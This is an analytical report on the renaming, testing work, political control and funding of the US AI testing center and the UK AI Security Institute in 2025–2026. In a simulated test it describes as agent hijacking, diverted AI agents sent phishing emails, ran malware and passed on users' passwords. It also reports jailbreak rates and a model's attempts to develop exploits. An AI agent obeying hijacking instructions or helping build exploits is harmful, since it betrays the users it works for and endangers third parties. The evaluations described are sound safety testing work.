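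The plan put the center in charge of testing frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also gave the center the lead in assessing adversaries' systems. The center was to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate", which left officials free to withhold some.

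For most of the other work, the center would support or join larger agencies. It would help to:

- gather and share intelligence on foreign AI projects;
- protect American developers from hackers and from insiders who might steal their work;
- write technical standards for high-security data centers;
- prepare incident response teams for failures and attacks involving AI;
- share warnings about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

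The center also had to help federal agencies test their own AI systems, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods.

One of the plan's recommendations partly restored what Lutnick had left out in June. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness, all familiar subjects in AI safety, with the center as a partner. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, control research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits, and robustness research tries to make systems harder to trick. The plan justified the program on military grounds, saying that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer and that armed forces can't safely rely on a system they can't predict.

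The plan also directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework, a general guide for organizations that use AI. The administration objected to these subjects, and to the word "safety", far more than to the technical study of dangerous models. A testing body could therefore continue most of its work, provided that little of it concerned bias.

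However, the plan was only a list of recommendations. It gave the center no legal right to see a model and did not specify who would pay for the extra work. According to the Wilson Center's August 2026 audit, agencies had produced a finished public result for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine, and the other 33 could not be verified from public information.

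### Testing DeepSeek and its successors

The center released the first large public product of its new mandate on 30 September 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built privately by the center with universities and other agencies.

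| What the center measured | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, across 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
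| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

In a hijacking test, an attacker tries to divert an agent from the task its user gave it. The center ran these tests in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. This is a practical danger for any company that lets an agent read its email, regardless of the company's views on China.

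The center treated DeepSeek fairly in the hijacking and jailbreaking comparisons by reporting results for its most secure model, so the gaps of 12 times and 94% to 8% did not come from choosing its weakest product. The cost comparison was less fair because it used only one of the four American models. It shows that a buyer could find a cheaper American alternative, but not that American models were generally cheaper. The test of political content covered only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so it could not reveal other political slants in the American models.

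Lutnick went beyond the results when he presented them, declaring that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The center had also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, which suggests that many developers disagreed with him.

The next evaluation came sooner after the model's release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and NIST published its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* on 12 December. The center judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones. It solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, it scored 56.2%, against 66.7% for Opus 4.

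The center also published a result that did not support the narrative of American dominance. Kimi scored 93.1% on one of two mathematics tests, beating every American model in the comparison, including GPT-5 at 91.8%. The written summary was slightly less favorable to Kimi than the table of scores. It described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, although Kimi led by 14 points on one of the two cyber tests and tied on the other. Readers could see the discrepancy because the center published all the scores.

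In the censorship tests, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. NIST warned against comparing these scores with the September ones because the center had since expanded its set of questions.

In 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including PortBench, a software engineering test it built itself that could not have been in models' training data. According to the scores NIST published, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's model may have learned from public problems during training, or PortBench may be better at separating strong models. Either way, a test like PortBench is worth building, because the public test alone made the two models look much closer.

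A later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was mixed. The center found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But NIST also reported that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open models the center had tested. NIST warned that people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, which is true of American open models too.

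The center and the UK institute jointly ran preliminary cyber tests on Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. According to NIST, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

### How much technical ability survived?

These reports are good evidence that the center could still test models well. Its staff could run a broad comparison, build private benchmarks, simulate attacks on agents and apply much of the same method to a new model within five weeks. They also published results favorable to a Chinese company and acknowledged when two sets of scores were not comparable. This work would have been difficult if the center had lost its best technical people or limited them to publicity.

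The center's reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot models are much weaker evidence about access. Anyone could already download those models, so the center didn't need permission from either company, and the reports don't show whether the 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI still worked.

It is also unclear what the reports achieved. The Wilson Center concluded that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a working evaluation program, not just a single report, but found no public record of how agencies used the findings when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. It suggested that the AI industry's confusion about how relevant benchmarks are might explain the lack of a record. Officials may also use the findings without publishing how.

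The standards work produced fewer results to judge. NIST has announced an initiative to help AI systems act securely on their users' behalf and work with one another. The center's applied systems team works on measurement science. The center also remained connected to the international network of safety institutes, which had taken the less controversial name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. No single test report could show whether this work was good, because a voluntary standard succeeds only if companies adopt it, and that can take years.

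### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the June announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited this to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, added that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun in Trump's first term. Carson had warned in February that losing technical staff would hurt American leadership in AI. He had reason to stress continuity in June because an administration is more likely to fund a body it regards as its own.

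Paulo Carvao of Harvard took the opposite view a month later, arguing that the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI marked a deeper change in national priorities (Carvao, 2025). In his account, the old institute stood for reducing long-term risks and for public accountability, while the new one put innovation, speed and global competitiveness above everything else.

Carson was mostly right about the testing. The center kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, its voluntary agreements and its place in NIST, and the evaluations that followed support his confidence in its skills. Carvao was closer to the truth about its purpose. All three new tasks concern America's position against foreign rivals or regulators, and the dropped tasks included the science of safety. But he drew the contrast too sharply, because an administration that cared only about speed would not have asked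 for the safety work in the Action Plan. Released later that month, the plan called for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks" and for research into why models behave as they do.

The change of purpose also affects how much outsiders can trust the center's tests. Lutnick wanted the center to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, which made it responsible for both testing and promoting the same companies. These roles did not conflict when it tested DeepSeek, because the American models did better on most of the tests, but they would if the center found a serious danger in a leading American model while its officials were arguing abroad that such models needed no further regulation.

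## Why did the US center gain a larger role and lose autonomy in 2026?

Until 2026, most of the negative findings the center published were about Chinese models. The most prominent warning about an American model came from its own developer. In April, Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

After that, AI testing mattered to people far above the center. *‘It feels like early COVID’* (Gold, CNN, August) described how the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department all had a part in overseeing AI, with little agreement about who was in charge. The center's technical staff and agreements with developers made it more useful to the government than before, so more powerful officials wanted a say in what it did.

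### Two directors in three months

That same month the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He started on Monday 20 April and was out of the job by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources blamed the White House for his departure and said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic.

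The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk.

The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. That statement doesn't explain why the department changed its mind in four days. Transformer also traced the decision to the White House, and partly to the White House's antipathy toward Anthropic.

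The reports describe a quarrel with Anthropic more than a worry about lenient testing, though it would be reasonable to object to a director who would have to test his former employer's products. Mitchell also noted reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time. If so, the government was relying on the company's model while objecting to its former employee.

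The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Yet the department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. In a letter to Lutnick, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed Fall among the people the White House had ousted (Khanna, 2026). The department described his departure as a resignation, and no detailed account contradicts that.

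Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 July noted that he had taken office at NIST only on 30 June. The department expected to announce a permanent director for the center within weeks, but almost four months later it still didn't have one.

### The announcement that disappeared

On 5 May, during Fall's short tenure, the center announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) added that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force. The center had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It now had agreements with five companies, up from two. These showed that American developers still cooperated with the center, which its reports on downloadable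 Chinese models had left unclear.

A few days later the announcement was gone from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told the center to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

The agreements seem to have survived. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as before. But the center has little chance of getting anyone to act on its results if it isn't allowed to attend meetings.

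### What the June order gave to other agencies

Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never names the center. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security) 60 days to set up a system that would work roughly like this:

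- The agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting several other officials.
- If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
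- The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can start fixing their systems early.

All of this is voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or any other permit for releasing a model.

The agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. This consultation, two levels above the center's own director, was the center's only route into the process. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had put the center in charge of testing frontier systems for national security risks. The order also covered only cyber abilities, so the center's work on biology and on the strength of safeguards had no obvious place in it.

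Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined" (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about it.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as officials who gained from the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group of agencies work that the center was already doing.

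There were arguments for both agencies. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does, and it can handle classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government can properly measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. He was arguing for using the center more, but the same point could equally support using the NSA. Some of Gold's sources thought that only the center had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. The two agencies already worked together, so the government did not have to choose one and silence the other.

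The center regained some of its role. In the summer, Transformer noted reports that it would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, and by October it had a role in the new testing framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is hard to say what that role involves because the White House has not made the framework public.

### Who restricted Anthropic's models?

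Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. Brennan Center (2026) described the June action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Officials worried about ways around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic called the action overblown and said it lacked a technical basis.

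Transformer's account suggests that the center's findings had little influence on the ban, even though the center belongs to the Commerce Department. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Even Lutnick, whose department signed the ban, appears to have had less influence than they did. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access, and the models eventually returned.

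OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The center had only a minor role in that decision too.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law authorizing it. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the president can decide in secret who releases what, and could favor friends or punish enemies. In theory the companies were free to refuse, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products.

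If the argument is right, the center's work has higher stakes than it did under Biden, because a bad result could now help keep a model off the market instead of leading to a private conversation with the developer. The events of June also showed that officials can make that decision without paying much attention to the results.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The White House replied with a general statement that many agencies contribute to the president's agenda.

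One argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which model to use. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A column in Semafor argued that the real value of early testing is the head start it gives the government in cyber defense and offense, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

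The case for silence is much weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download. Foreign governments and criminals can test those models themselves, so silence mainly keeps information from American companies deciding whether to use them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made roughly this complaint in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office (Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA, but pointed out that the center's reports on DeepSeek had warned developers about security weaknesses, and asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

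Despite the halt, NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Khanna cited that report in his letter of 13 August but complained that the center no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in its evaluations. It was strange for the Trump administration to drop these findings, because it had asked for such tests in its own Action Plan, though it had not required that the results be published.

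In November, five months into the pause, the center had not resumed normal publication. Outsiders can no longer check its summaries against its scores, as they could with the report on Kimi K2.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but did not disclose its contents. The June order had classified the cyber tests but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

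People who had attended briefings disclosed some of the contents the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on who could use them and a detailed log of everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to the final product, but leaves the developer less time to fix anything.

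The review would involve various officials, with no single office in charge. That might stop one agency from suppressing a finding, but it could also mean that nobody is responsible for acting on one. It also makes the center only one of several participants.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office.

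The secrecy affects allies as well. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question had practical importance for Britain, whose institute's access had been interrupted in September. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

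### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

The center changed its name again during this period. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" and issued an executive order directing the whole executive branch to do the same. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses the term for AI in general.

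The results are visible across government websites:

- NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a general page on the agency's AI work. It dates from 2017, and NIST last modified it on 30 September 2026.
- The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, describes itself in NSF's *Super Intelligence* as a major funder of "SI research".
- The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* applies the term to policies from 2025, before the change, including one that it now calls "The American SI Stack".

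The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date is unclear, but NIST's changes to its page suggest late September or soon after. Khanna still used the old name in mid-August, and Reuters used the new one on 12 October. The "AI" in the abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

We can learn less about the center from the 2026 renaming than from the 2025 one. In 2025, Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of a single body and rewrote its tasks. In 2026, the center was renamed because everything with "AI" in its title was being renamed, and there is no sign that it also got a new mission statement. "Innovation" moved ahead of "standards" in the name, which fits the administration's priorities, but word order is weak evidence.

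### Control moves to the White House

The more important changes that autumn affected who gave the center its instructions. In early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

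On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. That would be around April, the month of the Mythos announcement and Burns's dismissal. If the date is right, the White House was helping to run the center before it deleted the May announcement or stopped the reports in June. Because the commerce secretary had invited this help, the White House did not simply take the center from an unwilling department.

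*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November published by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center formally remained part of the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement is hard for Congress or the press to examine because there may be no written order and no single person accountable for it.

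Eleven days later Cairncross lost his job. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him. The headline links the dismissal to outages, not to the center. But Cairncross had been one of the center's two White House managers and one of the officials who silenced it, and his office had refused to release the framework documents. His successor could keep those arrangements, drop them or ignore the center.

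### More influence or less freedom?

Critics told the Associated Press that the center's link to the White House might turn technical judgments about cybersecurity or biological weapons into political ones. They feared officials would alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could do this work for the public.

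Other people saw an opportunity, because a center close to the president could have more prominence and perhaps more money than the $10 million a year it receives now. It might also have more to do. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, and the center would be an obvious choice for that job.

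The hopeful view has some support. In June the center had relevant test results, but almost no one with power used them. Three of its officials working in offices near the people who make such decisions would probably have had a better chance of getting the results used. The UK institute benefited from a similar link through Jade Leung's dual role.

Burnham published the UK institute's warning about loss of control the day after it was dated, whereas the White House used its influence over the American center to remove a director, delete an announcement and stop reports. The milder of the critics' two fears, that the center would be muted, had therefore already come true when they voiced it, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

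Influence that depends on personal access is also fragile, as the firing of Cairncross showed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, had warned in June that the administration was willing to change its approach rapidly if the president's views shifted. If the center's new supporters left or lost interest, it would have neither their protection nor the public reputation it had been building through its reports.

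### How the center scores on the seven parts

| Part | Record in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Still a unit of NIST, under a new name | Kept |
| Mandate | Still tests models, but other agencies lead the cyber tests; has a part in the framework | Kept, with less authority |
| Money | About $10 million a year from Congress | Small, with no reported cut |
| Staff | About 30 people, with some departures and no permanent director | Weakened, especially at the top |
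| Access to models | Agreements with five companies instead of two | Improved, but still voluntary |
| Publication | Told to stop in June; at least one joint report since | Mostly lost |
| Independence | White House officials help manage it and have intervened over its director and its reports | Mostly lost |

The score for access may be too high, because an agreement shows only that a company is willing to hand over a model. The testers may not have had the time and people to learn much from it. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies credited the UK institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities, and neither credited the US center with finding any. The center may have reported its findings privately or focused on other kinds of tests.

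The scores for publication and independence are harder to dispute, and each loss makes the other worse. The US center could show that its work is honest despite political control if it still published its methods and test results, as it did for the Chinese models in 2025. Without publication, trust in its work has to rest on its independence, which it has also lost.

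## What happened to the institutes' money and staff?

The White House gained control of the US center in 2026 without cutting its budget. The center received about $10 million a year both before and after its first renaming. The UK institute has a much larger budget, which shrank slightly in the first spending plan after its own renaming. It then won a large increase in October 2026.

| Year | UK institute | US center |
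|---|---|---|
| Start | £100 million for the Taskforce, announced in 2023 | Up to $10 million, for 2024 |
| 2025 | £66 million | 2024 budget extended, after a request for nearly $50 million |
| 2026 | £60 million, plus any early share of an extra £120 million | $10 million |
| 2027 to 2029 | £60 million a year planned, plus the rest of the £120 million | Congress decides year by year |

The British financial year starts in April and the American one in the previous October, so the rows match only roughly. The first British figure is start-up money for the Taskforce, not a yearly budget, and the Taskforce had two other jobs besides testing models.

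### Britain's flat plan and its October increase

When the UK government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

In June 2025 the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead, which gave the institute its first long-term settlement under the new name. It got £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October its parent department, DSIT (2025), split the money into £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030. This was 9% less than the £66 million the institute had in the year before. Inflation will reduce its value further. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in the last year will buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first.

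Ministers were praising the institute but planned to keep it the same size. DSIT said in a footnote that the institute's funding was to "maintain current operations". DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow faster than inflation, and the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky scientific projects, would rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period.

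DSIT's four-year spending plan was also not fixed. DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money between years or away from programs that fell short of its expectations. In its budget memorandum for 2026–27, it noted that ministers could redeploy unspent money during the year. The government then abolished DSIT in July 2026.

The institute got more money despite the break-up. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised it an "additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards. John Healey, the chancellor, included the sum in his Budget four days later. Press totals for the whole AI package range from over £600 million in Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) to over £700 million in Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), but both articles put the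 institute's share at £120 million.

HM Treasury attached no number of years to that sum. This was not its practice throughout the package, since Stan lists £23 million "over three years" for a new institute studying AI and the economy. The size of the increase depends heavily on the missing number:

| If the £120 million covers | Yearly budget during that time | Change from £60 million |
|---|---|---|
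| One year | £180 million | Three times as much |
| Three years | £100 million | Up by two-thirds |
| Four years | £90 million | Up by half |

Any of these would more than make up for the earlier drop. With £180 million for only one year, however, the institute could buy a lot of computing power but could not safely hire people whose salaries it would have to pay out of £60 million the next year.

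### Ten million dollars, and what it leaves out

Congress first set aside up to $10 million for the US center in the 2024 budget. President Biden asked for nearly $50 million for the center and related AI work at NIST in 2025. Congress never agreed on a detailed budget for that year, and in March 2025 it extended the old one. The center had therefore missed out on the biggest increase anyone had proposed for it well before Howard Lutnick renamed it.

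In November 2026 the allocation was still $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that agencies would spend $5 billion on promoting AI in scientific research, which is 500 times the center's yearly allocation (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said then that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

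The Associated Press put the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, without showing the calculation. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, a UK budget of £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the center's allocation. With the 2025–26 figure of £66 million, the fraction is about one-ninth. If the extra £120 million lasts three years, the fraction will soon fall to about one-thirteenth.

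These figures are the budgets of two bodies, which differ from what the two governments spend on testing AI. DSIT's figure covers research and development, and is not broken down into salaries, computing and grants. Some of the AI Security Institute's money goes to outsiders. The institute counts more than £15 million in grant funding as part of its work. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* shows that it has also looked for a contractor to help test those capabilities.

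Spending on computing is harder to trace in the budget. The 2025 settlement that gave the institute its £240 million also funded, under a separate heading, a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. If the institute runs experiments on those machines, part of the cost will be in another body's budget.

The American figure is also incomplete. Universities and other agencies helped the center build the private benchmarks it used on DeepSeek, and the $10 million would not include the time of staff those partners paid. It also would not include the cyber tests that the June 2026 order assigned to the National Security Agency and others. The US government may be spending far more on testing AI models than the center's budget reflects, though fewer of the results are likely to become public.

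### Headcounts and pay

The gap in staff is narrower than the gap in money. The British AI Security Institute advertises "over 100 technical staff", some of them senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it is growing quickly. The US center has about 30 people. The ratio is a little over three to one, though the British number excludes administrators and policy staff.

A rough comparison of funding per employee helps explain the difference. The US center has about $330,000 for each member of staff, while the UK institute has up to £600,000 (about $800,000) for each technical employee. The UK figure would be lower if it included non-technical staff. Even so, after paying salaries, the UK institute probably has much more left for computing, grants and contractors. Without those, a testing team can try fewer attacks on a model and run fewer long tasks.

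Leading AI developers can offer experienced researchers several times what either body can pay. Most US federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and the UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is almost exactly the same at the exchange rate above. Both governments therefore have to recruit people who want the work enough to take a large pay cut, and these people may be quick to leave if ministers or officials make the work less worthwhile.

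### The NIST layoffs of 2025

The US center came closest to losing its staff in February 2025. Axios and other outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who include recent hires and some people who have just changed jobs. The threat was worse for the center than for older parts of NIST because the center was barely a year old, so many of its staff were new to the government.

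In early March NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees, far fewer than the reports had predicted. Some of the center's staff left in this period, including its first director, but enough experts stayed to publish the large DeepSeek comparison seven months later. The threat of layoffs could still have done damage by itself, since engineers who read that their whole team may be gone within weeks have good reason to consider other jobs.

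The layoffs were part of a campaign to shrink the federal workforce, and they targeted probationary staff because those employees were easier to dismiss. Any new body would have been exposed. The layoffs are therefore good evidence of how fragile a young organization can be, but they only weakly suggest that the administration was hostile to the center.

More staff left the center in 2026, according to the Associated Press, which gave no numbers, and the center still had no permanent director. The UK institute was more stable in the autumn, with two directors.

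### How a body can weaken without a cut

A flat budget pays for a smaller share of the work if the work grows. The US center had agreements with two companies in 2024 and five in 2026. Divided evenly, $10 million comes to $5 million per company in 2024 and $2 million in 2026, without counting the work on Chinese models, standards and the many tasks in the AI Action Plan. The center doesn't budget by company, so these figures are crude, but funding has clearly fallen relative to the work.

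Britain faces the same pressure. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right that AI is speeding up the development of new models, the institute will have more models to test each year, and each may need harder tests than the last. The October increase would then look less generous, though still much better than the standstill DSIT had planned.

Annual funding causes a different problem, because managers who don't know their next budget will hesitate to sign a three-year computing contract or promise anyone a career. Even money that Congress has approved may arrive late. At the July hearing that Kovac covered, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants at the National Science Foundation, and about large differences between the foundation's planned spending and what it had actually allocated. There is no report of this happening to the center, but with $10 million and about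 30 staff, it would have trouble surviving a long delay.

Vacancies are easy to miss in the accounts. If a senior scientist leaves and nobody replaces her, the budget stays the same and the center saves some money, but the tests she designed go out of date.

New bodies can also draw staff away. Healey's Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their intended controls. The unit's work will be close to the institute's research on loss of control, and it will probably recruit the same kind of people. Britain may be safer with both, but the institute could lose some of its best staff to the unit.

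Dependence on companies is the weakness that is hardest to see in budgets. The same Budget created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered it up to £200 million in credits to use their models for free. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes the companies' contributions as resources and services rather than cash, including technical support and trusted access to models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. They also tie the lab to particular suppliers, and a ministry can't easily replace the credits if a supplier withdraws them.

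The lab is separate from the institute, but the institute depends on the same two companies for early access to models, and it cannot buy that access. When it lost access for 17 days in September 2026, it could not do an important part of its job, even though it still had all of its money and staff.

By August 2026, OpenAI had asked US policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent public tester, and more money would help the center do thorough work. But a small body that needs the companies it tests to help it win a bigger budget has a reason to avoid offending them.

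### Did the renamings cost them money?

The British institute's £66 million for 2025–26 came from a departmental budget set before the renaming, which suggests that the new name did not determine its funding. DSIT's overall settlement for that year was confirmed on 30 October 2024, according to a budget memorandum published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, more than three months before Peter Kyle announced the change. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, the institute opened applications for a new £5 million research fund, with up to £200,000 for each project, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. DSIT invited researchers and nonprofits from any country to apply.

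There is no evidence that the renaming caused the drop to £60 million that followed it. A government that had lost interest in the institute is unlikely to have given it a four-year budget, or another £120 million the following year. The Treasury probably saw it as an established body that could manage on slightly less, then changed its mind when AI became more alarming in 2026. The new name may have helped secure the increase, because HM Treasury listed the £120 million under "AI Security", beside money for cyber defence and biosecurity. However, the increase would have been easy to justify under the old name too.

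The US center's allocation did not drop. It was already small under Biden, who had asked for much more, and it stayed small under Trump, who renamed the center and gave it more tasks and more companies to test.

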